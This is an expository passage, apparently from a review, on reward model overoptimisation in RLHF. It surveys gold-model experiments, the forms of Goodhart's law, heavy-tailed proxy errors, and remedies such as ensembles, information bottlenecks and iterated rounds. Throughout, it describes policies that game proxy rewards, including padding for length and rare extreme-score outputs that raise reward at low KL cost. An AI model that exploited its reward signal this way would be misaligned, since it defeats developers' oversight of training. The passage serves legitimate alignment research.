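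If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the true score, the fraction is 0.75, so a proxy gain of 2 comes with an expected true gain of 1.5, and a proxy gain of 4 with an expected true gain of 3. The proxy score overstates the improvement by the same proportion at every level. Because the fraction is always positive, a higher proxy score means a higher expected true score, so this effect can't make the expected true score fall. The gold scores did fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions or another effect is at work.

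Gao and colleagues think most of the fall in gold score comes from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Answer length also illustrates causal Goodhart. Length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. They would expect this effect to look much like regressional Goodhart on their curves.

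In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes its models as too weak to do this and warns that the fitted curves might break down for more capable ones.

On this reading, proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to d, and the difference between their slope and a represents the regressional loss. The coefficient b mostly represents the extremal loss, so a smaller b in larger proxies would mean that they handle unfamiliar responses better. This is an interpretation of the fits, since none of the experiments isolated one effect from another. It also treats the proxy scores as close to linear in d, although the researchers could not fit them with a line.

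### Heavy-tailed errors

The conclusion that independent noise can't cause the true score to fall depends on the regressional formula's assumption that the noise is normal or narrowly bounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed noise, where the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. They prove that if the noise is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true score, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually brings the expected true score back to its starting value.

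An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose half of all responses have a true score of +1 and half have −1, so the average true score is zero before selection. We then keep only responses whose proxy score is at least t. The noise in the proxy score doesn't depend on the true score. In one version, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, it is never below 1, and the probability that it is at least x is 1/x³.

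| Threshold t | Average true score, normal noise | Average true score, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A bad response needs two more units of noise than a good one to reach the same score. With normal noise, those extra two units are very unlikely at a high threshold. With heavy-tailed noise, they make little difference. A score of 100 takes noise of 99 for a good response and 101 for a bad one, and the two are almost equally likely, so a high threshold selects almost entirely for noise. The gold score therefore rises and then falls as the threshold increases, even though the noise is independent of quality.

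Independent noise can make selection useless, but it still can't push the average below its starting point. If the noise has the same distribution for every response, a good response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a bad one. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n. Both of Gao and colleagues' formulas eventually fall below the initial policy's average, which requires the errors to depend on the quality of the response. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example.

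In this 2025 paper, the largest errors fall on the outcomes with the lowest true scores, so maximising the proxy drives the true score to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law "strong" when optimising the proxy is harmful and "weak" when it is merely useless. They also find that which case occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution.

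Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy scores of the initial policy's responses have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. This policy behaves like the initial policy nearly all the time but very occasionally gives a response with an extremely high proxy score. Its average true score is about the same as the initial policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

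Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot with the larger one. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from the chatbot and raised the average score by only a few hundredths of a point.

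This is puzzling because they also prove that light-tailed errors do not cause overoptimisation if they are independent of the true score. With such errors, a true score with no upper limit keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. They think the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment depended on the true score. In one of their examples of such dependence, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors are large for middling responses and zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, so the expected true score returns to its average even though the errors are light-tailed.

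Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they measured the tails of the reward rather than the error, and used different models from OpenAI's. They say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors after all, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the public ones. A gold-model experiment is a good way to settle this, because the error on every response is the difference between the proxy and gold scores, once they are on the same scale. Researchers could check whether the error is heavy-tailed and whether it depends on the gold score.

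Other theoretical work suggests the hump is only one possible shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), best-of-n can keep improving on problems with checkable answers even when rewards are heavy-tailed, provided correct responses dominate the extreme scores.

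### The forms outside the original experiment

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the initial policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether the curves also describe DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with seven strengths of the KL constraint for each.

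This study used human labels and a GPT-4 Turbo judge instead of a gold model. The labels came from about 92,000 comparisons between summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. The judge was prompted to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. Disagreement between the judge and the human labellers could therefore account for part of any fall in the win rate.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model started to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO.

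Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning form, with the win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n form is itself a quadratic in d. The results therefore support d as the measure of distance but don't favour the logarithmic form over the best-of-n form. Finer distinctions would be hard to draw because the evaluation used 256 prompts, and with one comparison per prompt, a win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±6 percentage points. Neither form can hold at every distance, since both eventually fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

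A method without a proxy can still overoptimise because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the comparisons leave the policy badly underdetermined. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The DPO loss only requires these two to be equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them satisfies this, but so does one that always gives the third response, which appears in no comparison. Real datasets cover a minute fraction of the possible responses, so training can move probability onto text that nobody has judged.

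*RePO* (2025) introduces a method with no reference policy, so there is no KL divergence to put in the formula. It instead defines d as the average margin by which the policy favours preferred responses over rejected ones during training, again uses GPT-4 win rates as the outcome, and reports that the reinforcement learning form fits well. Since d measures something else here, the fit is evidence that the formula can describe another hump-shaped curve, but it doesn't confirm the relationship with KL divergence that Gao and colleagues measured.

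In a 2026 gold-model experiment, Raychev and colleagues reproduced the fall with a very different proxy, one that reasons in writing before giving its verdict. They used it to train a policy to write stories. Both models had 4 billion parameters. They then used the gold model's choices between stories from successive versions of the policy to give each version an Elo rating, like those used in chess. The rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460 of training. When the proxy gave its verdict without reasoning first, the peak was 961.

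## Testing remedies and training choices against a gold model

Once researchers can see where the gold score peaks, they can test ways to prevent its later decline. With a gold model, they can train every method on the same labels, run each one on the same prompts and random seeds, and score all the results on one scale.

Testing both methods on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts get high scores from any policy and others get low ones, and this variation largely cancels. Suppose each method's gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the two methods' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8. With 1,000 shared prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.02. Separate prompts would give √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.045, and reaching 0.02 would take 5,000 prompts per method. Shared prompts don't remove the variation between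 training runs, so a good comparison also repeats the training with several seeds.

Researchers can also distinguish a method that raises the peak gold score from one that only delays it. They can also use the gold score to choose settings. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL penalty that produced its best final gold score. This treats the methods equally, but a developer has no gold score and may choose a worse setting. A method that works over a wide range of settings is therefore more useful in practice than such a comparison suggests.

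### Ensembles of proxies

An ensemble combines the scores of several proxies into one reward. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same labels and changed only the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They hoped that a response which exploited a fault in one proxy would not fool the other four. If R₁ to R₅ are the five scores for a response, the three rewards they tested are

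mean: R = (R₁ + … + R₅) / 5

worst case: R = the lowest of R₁, …, R₅

variance-penalised: R = mean − λ × variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the five scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In an invented example of how they differ, five proxies score response A at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and response B at 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2.

| Reward | Response A | Response B |
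|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Worst case | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.20 |

One proxy's inflated score puts A ahead on the mean, but the other two rewards favour B. None of the three rewards corrects an error that all five proxies make, which could well happen when they share a pretrained model. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same λ penalises disagreement more heavily. In these experiments, most reasonable values of λ worked well.

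For best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensembles ended with a gold score about 30% higher than the average for the five proxies used individually. With 25% of the labels reversed, the improvement was about 75% (the paper's abstract says "up to 70%"). The worst-case and variance-penalised rewards showed no overoptimisation with either set of labels, but the mean reward did with the noisy labels.

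These runs stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Coste and colleagues found it hard to observe overoptimisation at all within that range without label noise, so the absence of a decline is weaker evidence with clean labels than with noisy ones.

The percentages also need care, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is an improvement of 75%, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be from 1.4 to 1.7, or 21%. A win rate avoids this problem. Coste and colleagues compared the gold scores of the final responses prompt by prompt and counted how often the ensemble beat a single proxy. With noisy labels, the variance-penalised ensemble's win rates were:

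| Proxy size | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7M | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44M | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3B | 73.8% | 63.1% |

At 44 million parameters, the improvement of about 75% corresponds to winning 58% of comparisons, where 50% means no difference, so the ensemble's advantage on a typical prompt is modest. In best-of-n, the mean did nearly as well as the variance penalty, with win rates of 57.8% at 44 million parameters and 72.3% at 1.3 billion. Its weakness was clearer under PPO, where its win rate with the smallest proxies was only 50.8%.

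PPO's results also depended on the KL penalty. Without one, the two conservative rewards reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. With a penalty of 0.01, they prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to do the same, and the policy then improved much less. When the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores remained stable.

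With noisy labels, the variance between the five proxies' scores grew about two and a half times during PPO when the policy was optimised for the mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. This supports the explanation that the policy had been moving towards responses that some proxies overrated, and that the penalty mostly stopped it.

Coste and colleagues evaluated their policies only with the gold model, but they also printed a few sample responses. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single proxy gave the right airport and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policies trained on the two conservative rewards avoided the repetition, but one placed the airport about 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city. It is roughly 14 miles south of the centre. Two answers prove little, but they show how a remedy can remove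 an obvious symptom of overoptimisation and still leave factual errors that a gold model may not penalise.

### An information bottleneck

Miao and colleagues changed how the proxy itself works, rather than combining unchanged proxies in an ensemble. A standard reward model calculates its score from a large internal representation of the response, and any feature recorded there can affect the score. Their model, InfoRM, compresses the representation into a short vector and calculates the score from that alone. The vector had 128 numbers in the best setting they tried.

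The compression is deliberately noisy. For each number in the vector, the network produces a mean and a standard deviation, and the value is drawn from the corresponding normal distribution. Training maximises the average of

log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) − κ × [ KL(preferred) + KL(rejected) ],

where each KL term measures how far the distribution for that response is from a standard normal distribution. The coefficient κ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper calls it β.) If every response had the standard normal distribution, the penalty would be zero but the vector would contain no information about the response. Recording a feature requires a departure from that distribution, so training keeps the feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

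Miao and colleagues describe this as filtering out information that is irrelevant to human preferences, and their main example is length. But the labels alone determine what counts as relevant. If raters tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, and the objective rewards keeping it. Even so, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained against a standard reward model, on a wide range of datasets. The bottleneck seems to weaken the preference for length, though the objective doesn't guarantee this.

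In the gold-model experiments, which used PPO, the gold score of the policy trained against a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy eventually fell, especially when 25% of the labels were reversed. With InfoRM, the gold score kept rising throughout the runs, with or without the reversed labels. InfoRM kept its advantage with smaller proxies, and also when the researchers optimised the policy on prompts from Flan, a collection of tasks that the proxy had not seen in training.

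They also tried to match InfoRM by adding a KL penalty to the standard proxy. Raising the penalty helped up to 0.001, but stronger penalties reduced the final gold score. With a single proxy, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation. The effect of a given penalty depends on the scale of the proxy's scores, so the two figures don't conflict.

To test InfoRM outside the simulation, Miao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on comparisons made by people. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies' responses, with each pair presented in both orders. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM's policy won and lost against each opponent; the rest were ties. The first two test sets come from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and the last consists of Reddit posts to summarise.

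| InfoRM against | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard proxy | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard proxy with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |

InfoRM did better in GPT-4's evaluation as well as the gold model's. This is useful support because the proxies in this experiment were trained on human labels, which GPT-4 had no part in producing. But the evaluation still comes from a language model, and the researchers also used GPT-4's win rates to select settings. They report that these win rates vary with the wording of the prompt.

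The same table offers indirect evidence on ensembles. On the helpful dialogues and the summaries, InfoRM's lead over the ensemble, measured as wins minus losses, was smaller than its lead over the standard proxy with a KL penalty. On the other two sets the leads were practically the same, so there the ensemble looks no better than one proxy with a well-chosen penalty. A direct comparison could come out differently, because two policies' results against a shared opponent don't determine which would beat the other.

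Miao and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that developers could use without a gold model. Responses that GPT-4 flagged as overoptimised, such as repetitive text or needless refusals, usually lay far from the initial policy's responses in InfoRM's compressed space. To calculate their Cluster Separation Index, they group the new policy's responses into clusters, measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the initial policy, and sum these distances, weighted by cluster size. During training against a standard proxy, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change. The index works only with a bottleneck model, because outliers in a standard proxy's representation were often ordinary responses.

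### Correcting for the shift in responses

A proxy is trained on the initial policy's responses but then has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimisation as a consequence of this shift. A proxy with limited capacity can't match the gold model everywhere, so training fits it as well as possible to the responses in its data. Even with unlimited data from the initial policy, the resulting proxy would generally not be the best one for the current policy's responses.

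The obvious solution is to collect new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones, through a technique called importance weighting. When they retrain the proxy, they multiply the loss on each comparison by

w = [ π(a | x) × π(b | x) ] / [ π₀(a | x) × π₀(b | x) ],

where a and b are the two responses, π is the current policy and π₀ is the initial one. If both responses are now three times as likely as they were at the start, the pair counts nine times. If both are a third as likely, it counts one-ninth. With enough data, the weighted loss on the old comparisons equals the loss the proxy would have on fresh comparisons from the current policy.

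These weights become extreme for full responses, because a response's probability is a product over many words. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the current policy is about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start. A pair of such responses would have a weight of almost 500 million, and a handful of pairs could dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their language-model experiments. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so nearly all the comparisons count almost equally. The result is much closer to ordinary training than to the correction in the theory.

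Retraining the proxy after every update would take too much compute, so the researchers optimise the policy for 100,000 training samples, retrain the proxy, and continue. After each retraining, they measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one, because they expect the retrained proxy to be accurate near the latest policy.

Their gold model was an 8-billion-parameter public reward model from the Skywork series. They measured how often it preferred the policy's response to a reference response in the dataset:

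| Task and policy | PPO | Corrected method, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 percentage points, and the other rows are single runs. The gain on summaries is large relative to that variation, but the gains of about three points on the chatbot task could easily be due to chance.

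An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, suggests that the weights are not the main reason for the improvement. In a single run on the summarisation task, PPO scored 59.6%. Changing the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original proxy raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. About two-thirds of the total gain came from changing the reference point, which doesn't require retraining the proxy. The new reference point weakens the penalty, but weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO did not do as well.

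Variation between runs makes the remaining third hard to interpret. When the researchers tried different powers for the weights, 0.001 and 0.01 both gave about 74.3%, while 0.003 gave 70.0%. There is no obvious reason for an intermediate value to do worse, so differences of around four points may be noise. Every setting still beat that comparison's PPO run, which scored 64.4%.

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, in place of the gold model. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons with the reference, and the three-stage method won 70.4%. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one particular reward model. But GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training data and judged the outcome, so this was a second simulation without an outside judge, and it doesn't show whether people would rank the methods in the same order.

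### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Developers who can afford more labels often run RLHF in rounds. In each round, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, train a new proxy and optimise the policy against it. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much these repeated rounds should help.

Over a distance d, one round of optimisation gains d(a − b·log d) in gold score. Suppose the developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. A round that covers d/k gains

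(d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)),

and k such rounds gain

d(a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k.

Splitting the optimisation therefore adds b·d·log k. The curve is steepest at the start, and each new proxy returns the policy there. The term in a doesn't change, so on Gao and colleagues' interpretation, new rounds reduce the extremal losses represented by b but not the regressional losses.

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, the total gain in gold score is 5.0 standard deviations after one round, 8.5 after two, 10.5 after three and 12.0 after four. Each extra round adds less than the one before because log k grows more slowly as k increases.

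The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances measured in d add up, so that k rounds of d/k take the policy a distance d from where it started. The second assumption is plausible for PPO, where d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the policy were a normal distribution and every round moved its mean in the same direction, the total distance would be exactly d. If each round moved the mean at right angles to the others, the total would be only d/√k.

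The formula must also fail for large k, since log k grows without bound. Gao and colleagues expected their curve to break down when the rounds became too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF against AlpacaFarm's gold model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most experiments with eight seeds, more than is usual in this field.

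The first round overoptimised badly, and the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. Later rounds avoided this collapse and reached higher gold scores. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed. For most methods, the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The results depended heavily on what the developer carried over from earlier rounds. The best approach was to train each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from its initial version every round. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample drawn from every round, was less effective but still much better than stopping after one round. Because the training set stayed the same size, more data can't explain this improvement, so some of the benefit came from labelling newer responses.

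Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping all the old proxies and combining them. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the proxies' weights did noticeably better than using the latest proxy alone. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, using the average or worst-case score came close to matching the results from pooled data by the fourth round.

The best method's gains came from better proxies and shrank as those proxies approached the gold model. This levelling off looks like the slow growth of log k, but the method broke both of the formula's assumptions. Its later proxies had more data, which should reduce b, and its policy went back to its starting point each time, so the distances did not accumulate.

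The set-up closest to the formula, in which each round continued from the previous round's policy, did worst. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves less to choose from in later rounds. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's first and last weights produced steady improvement on average, but runs that had already overoptimised badly did not recover.

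The rounds were too long for this failure to refute Gao and colleagues' prediction. In their formula, a round that runs past d = exp(a/b) ends with a lower gold score than it began with, and repeating it adds to the loss. A fair test would stop each round near its peak gold score and start the next round from there. The failure does show that repeating rounds is risky in practice, because a developer who can't see the gold score may not know that the previous round went too far.

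Average scores can hide part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting them on a common scale. In every round, the two distributions grew apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round.

### Held-out accuracy and the optimised policy

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is much easier to measure than the effect of optimising against each one. Gao and colleagues suggested that this accuracy might determine how well a proxy resists overoptimisation, but in later experiments it did not reliably predict that resistance.

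Accuracy counts every pair equally, while optimisation depends mostly on the responses with the highest proxy scores. In the earlier best-of-n example, the four responses, sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, had gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, so the proxy ranked four of the six pairs correctly. A different proxy might sort the same responses as 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. It also ranks four pairs correctly, but its mistakes are all among the three responses it scores lowest.

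| n | Expected gold score, original proxy | Expected gold score, other proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Both proxies have an accuracy of 67%, yet one overoptimises and the other improves at every step.

Coste and colleagues saw something similar among five 44-million-parameter proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The proxy with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, and five proxies are too few to estimate a correlation, but picking the proxy with the lowest loss would not have been a safe way to avoid overoptimisation.

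Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM and the standard proxy were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from Anthropic's helpful dialogues (73.7% and 73.6%), although GPT-4 strongly preferred the policy trained against InfoRM. The gap was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where InfoRM scored 46.9% and the standard proxy 40.6%. Neither model had trained on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on unfamiliar material may therefore be a better guide to the quality of the trained policy, which fits the idea that overoptimisation takes the policy away from the proxy's training data.

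In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic set-up to test how well a proxy's accuracy predicts the performance of the policy optimised against it. The correlation was positive but weak, and proxies with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. The strength of the correlation also depended considerably on how they measured accuracy.

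In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for test sets that would better predict overoptimisation. They recommend pairs in which the good and bad responses differ as little as possible apart from correctness, several comparisons for each prompt, and responses from various models. They found that the test designs most closely correlated with the degree of overoptimisation were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. A proxy can resist overoptimisation and still be a poor guide to quality, so they advise using the degree of overoptimisation as one tool for designing a benchmark, not as its sole target.

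## The argument that results carry over to people

A gold-model experiment ranks policies by gold score, while a developer wants to know how people would rank them. Getting from one ranking to the other takes five premises:

1. Human preference behaves like one fixed function that gives each response a score.
2. The gold model is about as hard for the proxy to learn as human judgement is for a real reward model.
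3. The gold model's labels arise in much the same way as human labels, although people tire, hesitate and make systematic mistakes.
4. The gold model's errors about human preferences don't coincide with the proxy's, since comparing the two models can't reveal an error that both make.
5. The gold model's scores still deserve trust on the unusual text that heavy optimisation produces.

### One fixed preference

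The Bradley-Terry model already assumes a single preference function. In Ackermann and colleagues' description of RLHF, annotators choose according to their personal preferences, but the formula gives them all the same reward function.

Coste and colleagues put the usual rate of agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%, but this figure can't show whether the annotators share a preference. If every rater independently picks the better of two responses 85% of the time, two raters agree in 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 75% of cases. Two raters chosen at random also agree about 75% of the time if 85% of raters always pick one response and 15% always pick the other. The first group has one preference and some noise, while the second has two opposed preferences. A researcher could tell them apart by having each rater compare the same two responses twice, because raters in the first group would contradict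 themselves about a quarter of the time and raters in the second never would.

When raters' tastes differ, a single score per response may not be able to represent their majority preferences. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce, so a gold model that scores each response separately can't reproduce it either. The gold model that Raychev and colleagues used picks between two stories, so its choices could form such a cycle, but the Elo ratings fitted to those choices would not show it.

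Researchers can make the premise hold by choosing a fixed baseline response and defining quality as the share of a particular pool of raters who prefer the new response to it. Every response then gets one number, even if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. However, the number applies only to that baseline, that pool of raters and the instructions they were given, and a policy can score higher while getting worse for a minority of raters.

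The premise also implies that a response's value doesn't depend on what else the reader has seen. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version had the same opening line. A reader would probably like the tenth such story less than the first, but the gold model compares each pair separately. A human rater who saw only one pair would miss the repetition too. The premise is therefore more reasonable for judging single responses than for judging a policy that the same people will use every day.

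### The capacity gap

Coste and colleagues support the premise about difficulty by arguing that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity. Ackermann and colleagues extend this argument to the largest systems. They argue that developers of models such as GPT-4 use a large proxy to imitate a "very large 'human RM'" (reward model), and that a small proxy imitating a powerful gold model has a similar problem. They also assume that the proxy generally cannot represent the human reward function.

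If this is right, researchers can study a large-scale problem at small scale, provided that the gap between the two models is realistic. The gaps they have used vary enormously:

| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Gold size ÷ smallest proxy | Gold size ÷ largest proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M to 3B | 2,000 | 2 |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B | 7M to 1.3B | 1,000 | 5.4 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 8B | about 1B to 2.8B | 8 | 2.9 |
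| Aouad and colleagues | 70B | 0.6B to 4B | 117 | 17.5 |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B | 0.6B to 14B | 53 | 2.3 |

Nobody knows what ratio of gold model size to proxy size would best represent people, and parameter counts are a poor measure of how hard a function is to learn. In a small demonstration by Ackermann and colleagues, the true reward is a one-line formula that combines a distance with two sine waves, and the proxy is a network with four hidden units. The proxy was accurate for the initial policy's actions but soon became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. A very short formula can therefore be too complex for a small network. A gold model with 70 billion parameters may also have learned a fairly simple rule.

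Raychev and colleagues' gold model seems to have been easier to learn than the Reddit votes it was trained on. The gold model learned from 21,000 pairs of stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. A proxy an eighth of its size, trained on a similar number of pairs labelled by the gold model, matched 83.2% of the gold model's validation labels, which covered the same held-out stories. The comparison isn't exact, because the proxy reasoned before answering and was trained differently. Votes also depend partly on luck, which no model can predict, so some of the difference may come from luck rather than from the complexity of human taste.

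A more basic objection is that a network can compute a gold model's score from the prompt and response alone, but may not be able to compute a human's judgement that way. A rater can look up a fact, run code or remember yesterday's answer, and none of this is in the text that the proxy receives. With enough labels, a large enough proxy could in principle reproduce a gold model exactly, which would eliminate overoptimisation, whereas a proxy trained on human labels might have some error at any size. Gold-model experiments could therefore exaggerate the benefit of larger proxies.

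One reply is that researchers can vary the proxy's size and measure the effect. Gao and colleagues did so over a thousandfold range and found smooth trends. If a finding holds both when the gold model is twice the proxy's size and when it is 2,000 times the proxy's size, it doesn't depend on guessing the right ratio.

Raychev and colleagues' results allow the same check on a comparison of methods. They trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter policy, one that answered directly and one that reasoned first, against proxies of five sizes. Answering directly led to a higher peak gold rating at every size, as the size ratio fell from 53 to 2.3. From the smallest proxy to the largest, the lead was 41, 145, 135, 41 and 269 Elo points, with no clear pattern, and the 95% intervals for the two 41-point leads include zero. Varying the proxy therefore gives better support to claims about which method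 does better than to claims about how much better it does. It also leaves the objection partly unanswered, because the target in all these experiments is a network, so none of them can show what happens when no proxy of any size could match the target.

### Trusting the gold model on unusual text

A gold model's scores can't be wrong if they define quality within the experiment (the stipulated reading). If they instead estimate what people would say (the representative reading), they can be wrong, and more so for some responses than for others. The premise about unusual text is trivially true on the stipulated reading, but a conclusion about people requires the representative reading.

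Raychev and colleagues explicitly use the stipulated reading. They call their gold model a "learned anchor" and deny that it is an independently established measure of human writing quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) takes the representative reading and uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model "to approximate true human preference scores". Its experiment used 1,000 prompts and best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, or about 5 nats. Of three proxies, the standard reward model gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold model gave those selections the lowest, which the paper treats as strong evidence against the standard model. On the stipulated reading, the result shows only that the standard model's selections were the worst as measured by the gold model. It is evidence about human preferences only if the gold model still approximated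 them well at 5 nats.

Researchers usually check a gold model by measuring its agreement with people on held-out comparisons of ordinary text. Raychev and colleagues' 79% agreement comes from stories by human authors, and they point out that it doesn't establish agreement on the stories a policy writes after optimisation. Like a proxy, the gold model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, so the usual reasons for distrusting a proxy on unfamiliar text apply to it too. But nobody optimises the policy against the gold model, so a response that exploits a flaw found only in the proxy shouldn't inflate the gold model's score.

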